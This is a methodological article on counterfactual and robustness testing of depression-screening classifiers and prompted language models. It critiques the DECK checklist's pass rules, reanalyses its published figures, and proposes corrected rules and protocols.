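The carer's post still contains four first-person singular words, compared with seven in the original, so the keyword filter that Munz and colleagues used to find sentences about the writer would accept it. They also tried a grammar-based filter that looks for a first-person subject, and one in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from 2025, judged whether a text revealed anything about the writer's own experience of the symptom. All three filters gave the same share of relevant sentences in the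 top ten. However, those sentences closely resembled questionnaire statements and probably included few cases as difficult as the carer's post, so the result doesn't show that keywords are generally as good as a language model.

### How the carer's post should score

Changing "I" to "my partner" should lower a score for the writer's present state, but perhaps not to the base rate, because people who write about an ill partner may be under considerable strain themselves.

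Now suppose the carer adds, "I'm exhausted, and I cry in the car so the kids won't see." The score should rise, because she has described possible symptoms of her own. This directional test is useful because a model can pass the ordinary swap for the wrong reason. In *ReDSM5* (2025), a collection of Reddit posts labelled for symptoms of depression, posts with no symptoms contained more third-person singular words. A classifier trained on such data could learn that "he" and "she" mean "not depressed". It would correctly lower its score for the first version of the carer's post, but would fail to raise it when she describes her own distress.

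If forum moderators instead want to find posts in which *anyone* may be in danger, the score should stay high, because the husband's "I can't do this any more" is just as important when his wife reports it.

### Separating meaning from style

To find out why a score changed, a tester can vary who has the symptoms and whether the post uses first-person words separately, which takes four versions of each post. The scores below are invented. The "I"-counter detects symptoms regardless of who has them and gives a higher score if the text contains "I".

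| Version | Text | Correct model | "I"-counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's symptoms, with "I" | I feel hopeless about the future. I've barely slept this month. | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Writer's symptoms, without "I" | Feeling hopeless about the future. Barely slept this month. | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Sister's symptoms, with "I" | I think my sister feels hopeless about the future. I know she's barely slept this month. | 0.20 | 0.85 |
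| Sister's symptoms, without "I" | She feels hopeless about the future. She's barely slept this month. | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The ordinary swap compares the top row with the bottom row. The correct model's score falls by 0.65 and the "I"-counter's by 0.30, so both would pass a test that requires a fall of more than 0.1.

The other rows show where the "I"-counter fails. When the sister has the symptoms instead of the writer but "I" stays in the text, its score doesn't change. When the writer still has the symptoms but "I" is removed, its score falls by 0.30, although it should hardly change.

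The four versions aren't perfectly matched. "I think" adds some doubt, and "Feeling hopeless" sounds more like a diary entry. Leaving out the subject could also be weak evidence of depression in some settings, since *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* notes that depressed Weibo users often do it. Averaging over many posts and several wordings is therefore better than relying on one set of four.

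### Swapping "he" and "she"

If a post is about someone other than its writer, changing "she feels hopeless" to "he feels hopeless" doesn't change the symptom, and neither sentence gives direct information about the writer's mood. The score should therefore stay the same, which an invariance test can check.

A model could easily fail this test. *When are We Worried?* (2026) found that tweets containing "he" had higher average word-based anxiety scores than tweets containing "she". A classifier trained on similar text might learn to treat "he" as slightly more worrying. But the pattern comes from what people tend to write about men and women, so it isn't a good reason to score two otherwise identical posts differently.

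Clinical notes are less straightforward, because "he" or "she" usually refers to the patient. If the score measures what the note asserts, changing the pronoun should not change it. If it measures the probability of a diagnosis, the patient's gender could be evidence, because some conditions are more common in women or in men. In the German chats, the odds of psychiatric symptoms were 1.18 times as high for female users as for male users, after adjusting for age and word use. An odds ratio of that size would change a score by at most about 0.04, for example from 0.50 to 0.54, which is well within a tolerance of 0.1.

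For conditions with a larger gender gap, a statistically accurate score could fail the test. A developer may still prefer a score that doesn't change with gender, because they think two patients with the same description should get the same response. That is a decision about fairness, and measuring the model's accuracy can't settle it.

Swapping pronouns also requires care. "Her" can become either "him" or "his", and names have to match the new pronouns. Changing "he" to "she" in "he argues with his wife" makes the couple same-sex, unless the tester replaces "wife" with "husband". Some sentences, such as "She has felt low since giving birth", have no natural counterpart, so they don't belong in the test.

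A failure shows that the model responds to gendered words. Testers should report the average change with its sign to distinguish consistently higher scores for one gender from rises and falls that cancel out.

Passing the he/she swap test is weak evidence that a model treats men and women alike. Most first-person posts don't contain a "he" or "she" that refers to the writer, so the swap doesn't change the writer's gender. Men and women may also write differently. Female users of the German service used more first-person singular words than male users (11.7% against 10.8%), so a model that added points for each "I" would tend to score women higher and still pass every he/she swap. To find that kind of bias, developers have to compare the model's errors on posts by men and women, much as Rai and colleagues compared predictions for Black and White users.

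## Scoring the tests, with the DECK depression checklist as a worked case

After editing the posts and deciding which way each score should move, a tester needs a *pass rule*, the condition a pair of scores must meet to pass. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as the choice of edit.

DECK, the depression checklist that Novikova and Shkaruta based on CheckList, is a good case to study because they published a pass rate for every test and model. We can use those rates to check what each rule measured, and in several cases it wasn't what the paper concludes.

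### Choices in a pass rule

Suppose reversing a symptom statement should lower the score. Here are four invented pairs of scores, with a cut-off of 0.5 for the label.

| Original | Reversed | Does the label change? | Does the score fall by more than 0.1? | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | No | Yes | 12.7 |
| 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes | No | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | No | No | 98.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | No | No | 5.2 |

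Only the 0.53 pair passes a rule that requires the label to change, even though its score barely moved, and only the 0.95 pair passes a rule that requires the score to fall by more than 0.1. The 0.999 pair fails both rules, although its odds changed by far the most.

Testers usually compare odds by taking their natural logarithm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as the *log-odds*. For a two-class softmax, this equals *a* − *b*, the difference between the two numbers from the final layer. The scale suits evidence well because a given likelihood ratio always adds the same amount. In the earlier invented example, replacing the assertion of hopelessness with the denial multiplied the odds by 0.375. This lowers the log-odds by 0.98 at any base rate, but it lowers the probability by 16.5 percentage points at a base rate of 10% and by 20 points at a base rate of 50%.

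Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 multiplies the odds by about ten, but no clinic would treat the person differently. It is easy to report both scales, using probability to judge whether a change matters in practice and log-odds to judge whether the model responded at all.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.1 for sentiment models, and that number has no special meaning for depression. A fixed tolerance also lets some texts pass no matter what the classifier does, since a score of 0.06 can't fall by more than 0.1 and a score of 0.95 can't rise by more than 0.1. If a confident classifier scores half its texts near 0 and the other half near 1, about half of them will pass any "should not fall" test automatically.

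An invariance rule counts any rise or fall in the score against the model, while a directional rule penalizes only movement in the wrong direction. A directional rule can also require a minimum movement in the right direction, which a model whose score doesn't change would fail.

Finally, the tester has to decide which texts to count. If only 80 of 1,000 tweets contain "he", changing "he" to "she" leaves the other 920 untouched, and including them guarantees a pass rate of at least 92%. The *CheckList* software (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lets a tester exclude such texts by marking them as not applicable.

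### How certain is a pass rate?

A pass rate from a small set of texts needs a confidence interval. The textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of texts. If 57 out of 57 texts pass, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on 80,000 simulated test sets with between 3 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

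(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100% for 57 passes out of 57, and from 48% to 73% for 35 out of 57.

Both formulas assume that the texts are independent. Utterances from the same interview aren't, because a model that misjudges a person once will probably do so again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a standard error of 1.34 on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the usual formula gave 0.44. Testers can correct for this by treating each person as a unit, for example by repeatedly resampling whole people and recalculating the pass rate. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this. If a tester makes five edits of one post, those edits should also be treated as one unit.

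The software can also correct for the number of comparisons. DECK has 23 tests and seven trained models, which gives 161 pass rates. If each were compared with a benchmark at the usual 5% level, about eight would look significant even if there were no real differences.

Finding no significant change also doesn't show invariance, because a small test might miss a real change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests instead. Here, the tester might decide beforehand that an average change of up to 0.02 in either direction is harmless, and accept invariance only if the entire confidence interval for the average change lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

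### The 23 DECK tests

DECK's tests come in the three CheckList types.

| Tests | Edit | Texts | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 invariance | Change "he" to "she", or "she" to "he" | Both classes | The label changes |
| 3 minimum functionality | Change "I", "me", "my" and so on to the forms of "they", "he" or "she" | Labelled non-depressed | It predicts "depressed" |
| 1 minimum functionality | Change third-person pronouns to "I", "me", "my" and so on | Labelled depressed | It predicts "non-depressed" |
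| 9 directional | Add a symptom sentence, such as "I feel tired all the time" | Both classes | "Confidence" falls by more than 0.1 |
| 8 directional | Add a symptom-free sentence, such as "I feel rested and full of energy" | Both classes | "Confidence" rises by more than 0.1 |

The directional tests cover all nine PHQ-9 items. Each item has a test for the presence of the symptom and one for its absence, except sleep, which has only a test for presence.

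Novikova and Shkaruta trained three related language models, BERT, RoBERTa and the much smaller ALBERT, on three datasets:

- *Self-diagnosis tweets* (2,476 in the test set). The depressed class consists of tweets that people posted in the month before they reported a diagnosis of depression.
- *Health tweets* (57 in the test set). Half the collection is about depression. The other half is about cancer, stroke, heart attacks, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease.
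- *DAIC-WOZ interviews* (6,697 utterances in the test set). Each utterance takes its label from the participant's PHQ-9 score, so a depressed participant's most ordinary remark counts as depressed.

On DAIC-WOZ, BERT and ALBERT did no better than chance, so only RoBERTa was tested with the checklist. That leaves seven trained models. Below are each model's accuracy on unedited test texts and its average pass rate, calculated from the published results for each test.

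| Model and training data | Accuracy | He/she swaps | First-person pronoun tests | Symptom added | Symptom-free sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, self-diagnosis tweets | 75.5% | 98.1% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 46.3% |
| ALBERT, self-diagnosis tweets | 71.5% | 97.2% | 66.3% | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| RoBERTa, self-diagnosis tweets | 76.9% | 98.2% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| BERT, health tweets | 96.5% | 100% | 96.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
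| ALBERT, health tweets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| RoBERTa, health tweets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| RoBERTa, DAIC-WOZ | 68.4% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% | 81.2% |

The he/she swaps caused few problems, but the directional tests caused many, even for models with perfect accuracy. According to the paper's text, BERT did better with symptom-free sentences and the other two models did better with symptom sentences, but the paper's figures show the opposite on average.

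### What the averages hide

The tests for suicidal thoughts had the lowest average pass rate for every type of model: 56.5% for BERT, 65.9% for ALBERT and 70.5% for RoBERTa. Novikova and Shkaruta conclude that none of the models can detect such thoughts consistently.

BERT's 56.5% is the plain average of four very different numbers:

| Sentence added | Self-diagnosis tweets (2,476) | Health tweets (57) |
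|---|---|---|
| "I want to kill myself" or "I wish I were dead" | 37.2% | 77.2% |
| "I never think about killing myself" or similar | 46.6% | 64.9% |

The 57 health tweets have as much influence on this average as the 2,476 self-diagnosis tweets. If every tweet counted equally, the average would be 42.6%.

BERT's 37.2% pass rate for suicidal thoughts is the most alarming result in the paper. Taken at face value, it means that adding an explicit statement of suicidal intent lowered BERT's confidence by more than 0.1 in 63% of the self-diagnosis tweets, compared with only 12% when the added sentence was "I feel like a failure" or something similar. There is little evidence that ALBERT has a special weakness with suicidal thoughts. Its pass rate for them was only half a point below its pass rate for cognitive symptoms, such as low mood and poor concentration.

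The directional pass rates had almost no correlation with the standard performance measures (0.016). Novikova and Shkaruta therefore argue that relying only on standard measures can leave serious weaknesses undiscovered. That is probably true, but seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If we treat each model as one data point, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.76.

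AUC and the Brier score also contain less information here than usual, because the code in the paper's appendix computes them from the model's yes-or-no labels instead of its scores. This makes the Brier score equal to the error rate, and the AUC equal to the average of the model's accuracy on the two classes. None of the standard measures used the scores, which the directional tests depend on entirely.

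Training results also vary by chance. Novikova and Shkaruta ran the checklist only on the best version of each model. Six RoBERTa training runs on the self-diagnosis tweets differed only in their random starting point, yet their F1 scores averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.38. Another run with decent accuracy could have quite different pass rates, and an interval based on the number of texts doesn't include this variation.

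### Passing without responding

A model that gives every text the same score passes all 17 directional tests, because an added sentence never moves its score.

If that constant score is below the cut-off, the model always predicts "non-depressed". It then passes both he/she swaps and the three tests that replace "I" in non-depressed texts. It fails only the test that puts "I" into depressed texts. A model that has learned nothing would therefore have a perfect pass rate on 22 of the 23 tests. Its accuracy on the DAIC-WOZ test set would be 70.2%, higher than RoBERTa's 68.4%.

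A score that barely changes looks like a good explanation for some of RoBERTa's DAIC-WOZ results. The model had an AUC of only 51%, yet it passed five of the eight symptom-free tests on more than 99.9% of the utterances. However, a constant model would also have passed the symptom tests, and RoBERTa failed those on roughly 22% of the utterances, so its score was not constant.

Eight of the nine symptom tests had nearly identical pass rates, from 77.7% to 78.1%, although the added sentences ranged from "I have insomnia" to "I want to kill myself". One explanation is that adding almost any sentence lowered the score in about 22% of the utterances, whatever the sentence meant. A lower score counts as a failure when the sentence describes a symptom and as a pass when it doesn't, so the same effect could have produced both the failures and the near-perfect rates.

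Novikova and Shkaruta found no significant difference in length between the texts that failed and those that passed. That is some evidence against simple dilution, but it can't replace a neutral-sentence control.

### The 0.97% result

On DAIC-WOZ, RoBERTa has an oddly low pass rate of 0.97% for the symptom-free sentence "People say I keep a good pace". Pass rates for the other symptom-free tests on that dataset range from 66.8% to 99.99%, so 0.97% may be a misprint for 99.97%.

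If the 0.97% is a mistake, though, it was also used in the calculations. RoBERTa's published average of 72.2% for somatic symptoms (those that affect the body, such as tiredness) is correct only if it includes the 0.97%. Without that figure, the average is 75.8%, slightly above the 75.7% for cognitive symptoms. The paper's finding that RoBERTa does best on cognitive symptoms therefore depends on this one number.

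The result may also be real. The symptom-free suicide test uses three sentences and has a pass rate of 66.8%, which is what we would expect if one of the three nearly always failed. One candidate is "My family is happy I am alive", which, like "People say I keep a good pace", doesn't begin with "I". Perhaps the model's score rises after almost any sentence of that kind. The symptom test with the highest pass rate (82.8%) fits this guess, since it includes "People tell me I speak much slower now than usual". Results for each sentence would show whether the guess is right.

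### Confidence in which class?

DECK's directional rules refer to "prediction confidence", which could mean either the score for the depressed class or the score for whichever class the model predicts.

Suppose the depressed score is 0.2, so the model predicts "non-depressed" with a confidence of 0.8. We add "I feel hopeless about the future", and the depressed score rises to 0.4. That is a sensible response, and the model passes if "confidence" means the depressed score. If it means the score of the predicted class, the model fails, because its confidence in "non-depressed" has dropped from 0.8 to 0.6.

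The paper mostly supports the depressed-class reading, because it describes a pass as keeping the same confidence or moving towards "more depressed". In the worked example, Novikova and Shkaruta expect "depressed" with a confidence of 0.7 and get "depressed" with 0.52, which is a failure on either reading and so doesn't help decide between them. A footnote defines confidence as the value after softmax, but softmax returns one value per class, and the footnote doesn't specify which class is meant.

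NoOverfitting Lab's account of an earlier version of the tests suggests how the ambiguity arose. In that version, symptom sentences were added only to depressed texts and symptom-free sentences only to non-depressed ones, and the prediction could move only towards the text's own label. The published version adds both kinds of sentence to both classes, so its rule has to specify a class. The CheckList software avoids the problem by having the tester specify one, as in "label=1".

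The difference could be large for DAIC-WOZ, where RoBERTa labelled about 93% of the unedited utterances non-depressed. If the code used the predicted class, many of the failures after a symptom sentence was added could be correct responses. The code probably used the depressed class, but anyone who reuses these tests should check first.

### Pronoun tests that mostly measure accuracy

Novikova and Shkaruta report that pass rates on the first-person pronoun tests correlate with ordinary accuracy (0.72), and conclude that the models rely on how often a text uses "I". The evidence on first-person words gives some reason to use that frequency in classification, but these tests don't establish that the models do so.

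The tests that remove "I" use only texts from the non-depressed class, and the model passes if it predicts "non-depressed" after the edit, whatever it predicted before. A model that ignores pronouns and labels 70% of non-depressed texts correctly will therefore have a pass rate of 70%. The test that adds "I" has the same flaw, because it uses only depressed texts and expects the model to predict "depressed". We would expect pass rates to correlate with accuracy even if the models ignored pronouns.

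The paper doesn't give each model's accuracy on the separate classes before the edits, but we can work it out. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) gives formulas for recovering the number of correct labels from published measures. On the self-diagnosis tweets, ALBERT had an accuracy of 71.45%, so it got 707 of the 2,476 tweets wrong. Its F1 was 75.04%, and the number of depressed tweets it labelled correctly is:

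F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)) = 0.7504 × 707 / (2 × 0.2496) ≈ 1,063

The other 706 correct labels must be non-depressed tweets. The table compares these counts with the pronoun tests.

| Correct labels | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-depressed tweets (1,173)** | | |
| Unedited | 706 (60.2%) | 784 (66.8%) |
| "I" changed to "they" | 706 (60.2%) | 811 (69.1%) |
| "I" changed to "he" | 720 (61.4%) | 818 (69.7%) |
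| "I" changed to "she" | 728 (62.1%) | 823 (70.2%) |
| **Depressed tweets (1,303)** | | |
| Unedited | 1,063 (81.6%) | 1,120 (86.0%) |
| Third person changed to "I" | 1,063 (81.6%) | 1,121 (86.0%) |

The edits made very little difference. Removing "I" led RoBERTa to label 27 to 39 more tweets "non-depressed". This may be a small sign that it uses pronouns, or it may come from the bad grammar that a plain swap produces. Adding "I" to the depressed tweets changed the total by one. These are net figures, so more labels may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Many tweets probably contained no pronoun to replace.

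In two of the tests, ALBERT's totals are the same before and after the swaps. The swaps may not have changed any of its predictions, the changes may have cancelled out, or someone may have scored the unedited tweets by mistake. BERT is missing from the table because its published accuracy, 75.47%, doesn't correspond to any whole number of tweets out of 2,476.

The DAIC-WOZ figures have a bigger problem. By the same calculation, RoBERTa correctly labelled only 159 of the 1,994 utterances from depressed participants, or 8%. Yet on the test that adds "I" to such utterances and requires the label "depressed", the paper reports a pass rate of 91.96% in its main table and 100% in its appendix. Changing a few pronouns is very unlikely to have raised 8% to either figure. The model got 92.0% of the unedited utterances wrong, so the 91.96% may be a failure rate entered in the wrong column.

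A comparison with the unedited texts would have exposed these problems. Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2020), in *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, made that comparison when they tested how far a model relied on the names of illnesses in Reddit posts. The model's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.75 when they deleted the name of the illness that matched a post's label, to 0.68 when they replaced it with "illness", and to 0.57 when they replaced it with the name of a different illness. A model could use the same shortcut on DECK's health tweets, separating most tweets about depression from tweets about cancer or strokes by looking for the word "depression".

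### How the test sentences were chosen

Novikova and Shkaruta checked whether their symptom sentences sounded depressed by running them through the three types of model. They kept the sentences that most of the models classified as depressed, with a median confidence above 0.5. This left 17 of the original 18 directional tests.

DECK used models to choose its test sentences, then tested the same types of model on them. If the models don't recognise a real symptom, the sentence describing it may be left out of the test, which would hide the weakness. People with clinical knowledge should choose the sentences instead, without seeing any model's scores.

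A model could still fail the test after the screening, as BERT's results for suicidal thoughts show. A sentence that scores 0.6 on its own passes the screening, but it may still lower the score when added to a tweet that scores 0.9.

Some of the sentences are also doubtful for reasons unrelated to the models. "I am obsessed with food" could come from someone who loves cooking. "I am full of energy and excitement all the time!" is meant to show the absence of low mood, but a psychiatrist might wonder about mania. "My family is happy I am alive" is meant to show the absence of suicidal thoughts, but someone could write it after surviving a suicide attempt.

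DECK compares a text that contains the denial "I never think about killing myself" with the same text without it, but it is uncertain how the score should change. A tester can make a better-supported comparison with DECK's own sentences by checking that a text scores higher with "I want to kill myself" than with the denial.

Novikova and Shkaruta write that good results on a test show only that a model lacks one particular weakness, and that near-perfect results on he/she swaps don't show that it is free of gender bias. They want people to use DECK alongside standard measures. But they believe failures clearly demonstrate weaknesses, and they added the worst-performing sentences to the training data to improve the models. Their confidence about failures seems too strong, because a failure can also come from an ambiguous rule, a doubtful sentence or the effect of extra text.

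### A corrected rule

DECK's directional tests need only modest changes. For each text, the tester prepares three versions with a different sentence in the same place: one that asserts a symptom, one that denies the same symptom, and a neutral one of similar length. The score is always the score for the depressed class. A model passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- *f*(symptom) ≥ *f*(neutral) ≥ *f*(symptom-free)
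- odds with the symptom sentence ≥ 1.5 × odds with the symptom-free sentence

The factor of 1.5 is a judgement, and the tester should set it before seeing any results. In the earlier invented example, the odds were 2.7 times as high after an assertion of hopelessness as after a denial when the target was present state, and twice as high when the target was diagnosis. A correct model would meet the requirement in both cases.

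Here is how five invented models would do on a post that originally scores 0.70. DECK's rules compare each new score with 0.70 and allow a tolerance of 0.1.

| Model | Neutral | Symptom | Symptom-free | DECK: symptom test | DECK: symptom-free test | Ratio of odds | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never responds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | Fail |
| Falls after any added text | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Fail | Pass | 1.0 | Fail |
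| Moves slightly the wrong way | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Pass | Pass | 0.6 | Fail |
| Responds to meaning, with dilution | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 | Fail | Pass | 2.1 | Pass |
| Responds to meaning, without dilution | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Pass | Pass | 2.4 | Pass |

Under DECK's rules, the model whose score never changes and the one that gets both sentences backwards receive full marks. The model with dilution fails the symptom test, even though it distinguishes tiredness from energy. Adding the neutral sentence alone lowers this model's score by 0.20, so it fails an invariance test. This sensitivity to extra text is still a fault, and the tester should report it separately.

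For suicidal thoughts, the tester should drop the first condition and keep only the ratio, because it is unclear whether a denial should score above or below a neutral sentence.

Suppose the tester applies the rule to 200 posts, five from each of 40 writers, and 160 pass. The pass rate is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 74% to 85% if the posts are independent. In the extreme case where each writer's five posts all pass or all fail together, there are effectively only 40 observations, and the interval runs from 65% to 90%. If the developer had decided in advance that the lower end must reach 70%, the model would qualify only if the posts were treated as independent, so the tester needs to resample by writer before reporting the result.

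## Testing large language models that are prompted to screen

DECK's rules assume a trained classifier that always gives the same text the same score. A developer can now skip the training and give a general language model the post with an instruction such as "Rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the writer is currently depressed". A tester can still make the same three edits to the post and use the same reasoning to decide how the answer should change. But the instruction now defines what the model should assess, the answer may be a word or a rating, and repeating the same prompt can produce a different answer.

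### The prompt defines the target

Suppose the instruction is "Does this post show signs of depression?" and the tester changes "I feel hopeless" to "My sister feels hopeless". Either yes or no is defensible, because the instruction doesn't specify whose depression matters. "Is the writer depressed now?" makes clear that only the writer's depression matters, and it also rules out counting "I felt hopeless last year" as a current symptom.

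Published prompts often leave such questions open. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on a wide range of mental-health tasks. In one prompt, the models must choose the mental disorder that best fits a user's posts from five answers: anxiety, bipolar, depression, SuicideWatch and offmychest. The last two are Reddit forums, not disorders. The dataset's labels record where people posted rather than which disorder best fits their posts.

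Another of their prompts sorts users into five levels of suicide risk. The "behavior" level includes past self-harm, so changing "I cut myself" to "I used to cut myself" shouldn't change the answer. The prompt has no rule for denials, so "I'm not suicidal" could reasonably go in the lowest level, for people who show no sign of risk, or the next one up, for people who use the language of risk without being in danger. A tester would have to add a rule for denials before running a reversal test.

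### How much the answer varies between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which removes most of the variation between repeated runs but not necessarily all of it.

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their daily lives during lockdown. They ran each of three small open models three times on every transcript to estimate the speaker's anxiety and depression on a questionnaire scale from 0 to 21. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between speakers and close to 0 when nearly all comes from differences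 between runs.

The correlation between repeated runs on the same text stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 for Gemma-2-9B and between 0.89 and 0.93 for Phi-4. For depression, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.82 on transcripts typed by people, but only 0.38 on automatic transcripts with about 10% of the words wrong. If a model's scores had an overall standard deviation of 4 points, runs on the same text would typically differ from their average by about 0.9 points at a correlation of 0.95 and about 3.1 points at 0.38. Llama's result means that a tester can't assume the variation between runs is the same for edited posts as for the originals.

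A model can be consistently wrong, for example by ignoring "not" in every run. Gemma was the most consistent model, but its depression scores correlated less strongly with the speakers' own questionnaire scores than Phi-4's did (0.48 against 0.56).

The problem is worse when the language model also conducts the interview. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a system that questions simulated patients and estimates their BDI-II totals. Repeated runs with the same simulated patient produced substantially different totals, because both the questions and the answers varied. An easier way to test how such a system scores a denial is to save one transcript, edit the patient's answer and have the model score both versions.

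Random variation can look like a response to an edit. Suppose a model rates posts from 0 to 100, its ratings of the same post have a standard deviation of 8 points, and an invariance test allows a change of up to 10 points. If the edit has no effect at all, the difference between two averages of *k* runs has a standard error of 8√(2/*k*), and some pairs will fail by chance:

| Runs per version | Standard error of the difference | Pairs that fail by chance |
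|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 points | 38% |
| 5 | 5.1 points | 5% |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 0.5% |

One-word answers have the same problem. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, use the *flip rate*, the share of texts whose label changes after an edit. It can detect changes that don't show up in accuracy. When they added a false health claim to public health questions, two of their models had almost the same flip rate (about 19.5%), but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. They used temperature 0, which limits chance flips. At a higher temperature, a model that answers "yes" to a post in 90% of runs will give different answers in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the post is unedited.

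### A protocol for the three edits

These steps adapt the earlier tests to a prompted model:

1. Write the target into the prompt, including whose symptoms count, over what period, and what to do if the post contains no evidence. Use exactly the same prompt for every version of a post.
2. Ask for a rating from 0 to 100 if possible. If the screener has to answer "yes" or "no", use the share of runs that answer "yes". Some services also report the probability of each possible answer, which works like a classifier's score.
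3. Start a new conversation for each run. A model that can see both versions may respond to the comparison instead of the text.
4. Run each version at least ten times, at the temperature that the finished product will use. Count refusals and unusable answers separately. A model may respond to a suicidal post with a helpline number instead of a rating, and dropping those runs could remove the most serious cases from the test.
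5. Run the unedited post another ten times and compare the two sets of ten. The failure rate in this comparison shows how many failures to expect from chance alone.
6. Repeat everything with two or three rewordings of the prompt that keep its meaning, and record the exact model version, because providers update their models.

For a prompt about the writer's present state, the comparisons are:

| Edit | Compare the average ratings of | Pass if |
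|---|---|---|
| Reversal | "I feel hopeless" and "I don't feel hopeless" | The denial is lower, by more than chance explains |
| Positive sentence | The post with a positive sentence and with a neutral one | The positive version is at most 10 points higher |
| Change of person | "I feel hopeless" and "I think my sister feels hopeless" | The sister's version is clearly lower |
| Removal of "I" only | "I feel hopeless" and "Feeling hopeless" | The two are within 10 points |

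The corrected rule for DECK compared odds. That works here only if the rating is meant as a probability, since a severity rating has no odds. The rule also fails for the share of "yes" answers when all ten runs agree, because the odds are then zero or infinite.

These comparisons need six versions of each post, including the original. Running each version ten times with each of three prompts takes 36,000 runs for 200 posts. The second set of runs on the unedited posts adds 6,000, for a total of 42,000. Extra runs don't replace extra posts, so the confidence interval for the pass rate should still treat each writer as one unit.

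Testers should score the model's rating, not its explanation. Loweimi and colleagues also asked for the keywords behind each score. Phi-4's and Gemma's depression scores were closely correlated (0.84), but different models' keywords for depression hardly overlapped. About a fifth of Llama's keywords didn't appear in the transcript. A model could therefore mention the denial in its explanation without having used it to decide the rating.

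### Typing errors and irrelevant facts

Xiong and colleagues tested their 12 models on damaged text. They altered characters, words and sentences at three levels of intensity and ran every model at temperature 0. At the highest level, each type of edit affected 7% of characters or 20% of words. Every model became markedly less accurate at choosing among the five forum labels as the damage increased. The accuracy of Simpsybot, a model specialised for mental health, fell from 0.50 to 0.21, about the level of random guessing. On a separate task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for writing supportive replies fell from 4.59 to 1.92 out of 5.

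Most of these edits add noise to the text. One of the four sentence-level edits is "negation perturbation", but Xiong and colleagues don't report its results separately or describe changing any labels after it. If the edit turns "I want to die" into "I don't want to die", keeping the label makes sense for predicting the forum, but not for judging the writer's state. The benchmark's results on negation therefore can't be interpreted, and it doesn't test positive sentences or pronouns.

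Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) ran the study closest to a neutral-sentence control, *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*. They asked four models to estimate the risk of hospitalisation for 50 invented patients, each described by 15 relevant facts. Then they added up to 50 facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour and a liking for chocolate. They used four styles of prompt and ran each version five times, for 44,000 runs in total.

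The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that the irrelevant facts significantly affected the risk scores for all models and prompts. The change in score grew with the number of added facts for GPT-4o mini under all four prompts, for Llama 3.3 under three, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two, though one of the Claude results (p = 0.012) does not meet the study's corrected threshold of about 0.004. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the change did not grow significantly under most prompts.

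Panda and colleagues measured the size of each change without its sign, so rises and falls both count as instability. With the 8-point standard deviation from the earlier example and five runs per version, chance alone would produce an average unsigned change of about 4 points. Testing whether the changes grow as facts accumulate partly avoids this problem, but more facts could also make the runs vary more. A signed average would show whether irrelevant text raises or lowers the estimated risk, which a tester needs to know before adding a positive sentence.

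### Framing and language

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, June 2026) tested seven small open models on 653 ambiguous messages about distress, each written in a basic version and five "framings". It recorded whether each reply read more into the message than the user had stated. This measures the style of a reply, not a screening score.

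The "documentation" framing had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of such a reply by about 6. For Gemma-9B, the appendix gives a rate of 96%, compared with 35% for the basic version. The main text gives the rate as 0.63, but this is close to the difference between those two figures, so it may be an increase mislabelled as a rate.

This framing comes closest to a pronoun test, because it turns "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled" into a note that begins "Patient reports". But it also adds the word "distress" and suggests that a clinician is asking, and a clinician may well want more interpretation. The smallest change put "In a mental health support setting" before the original sentence and had no significant effect. The audit shows that these models respond to wording, but not that they confuse the writer's symptoms with someone else's. It doesn't test denials or added positive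 sentences.

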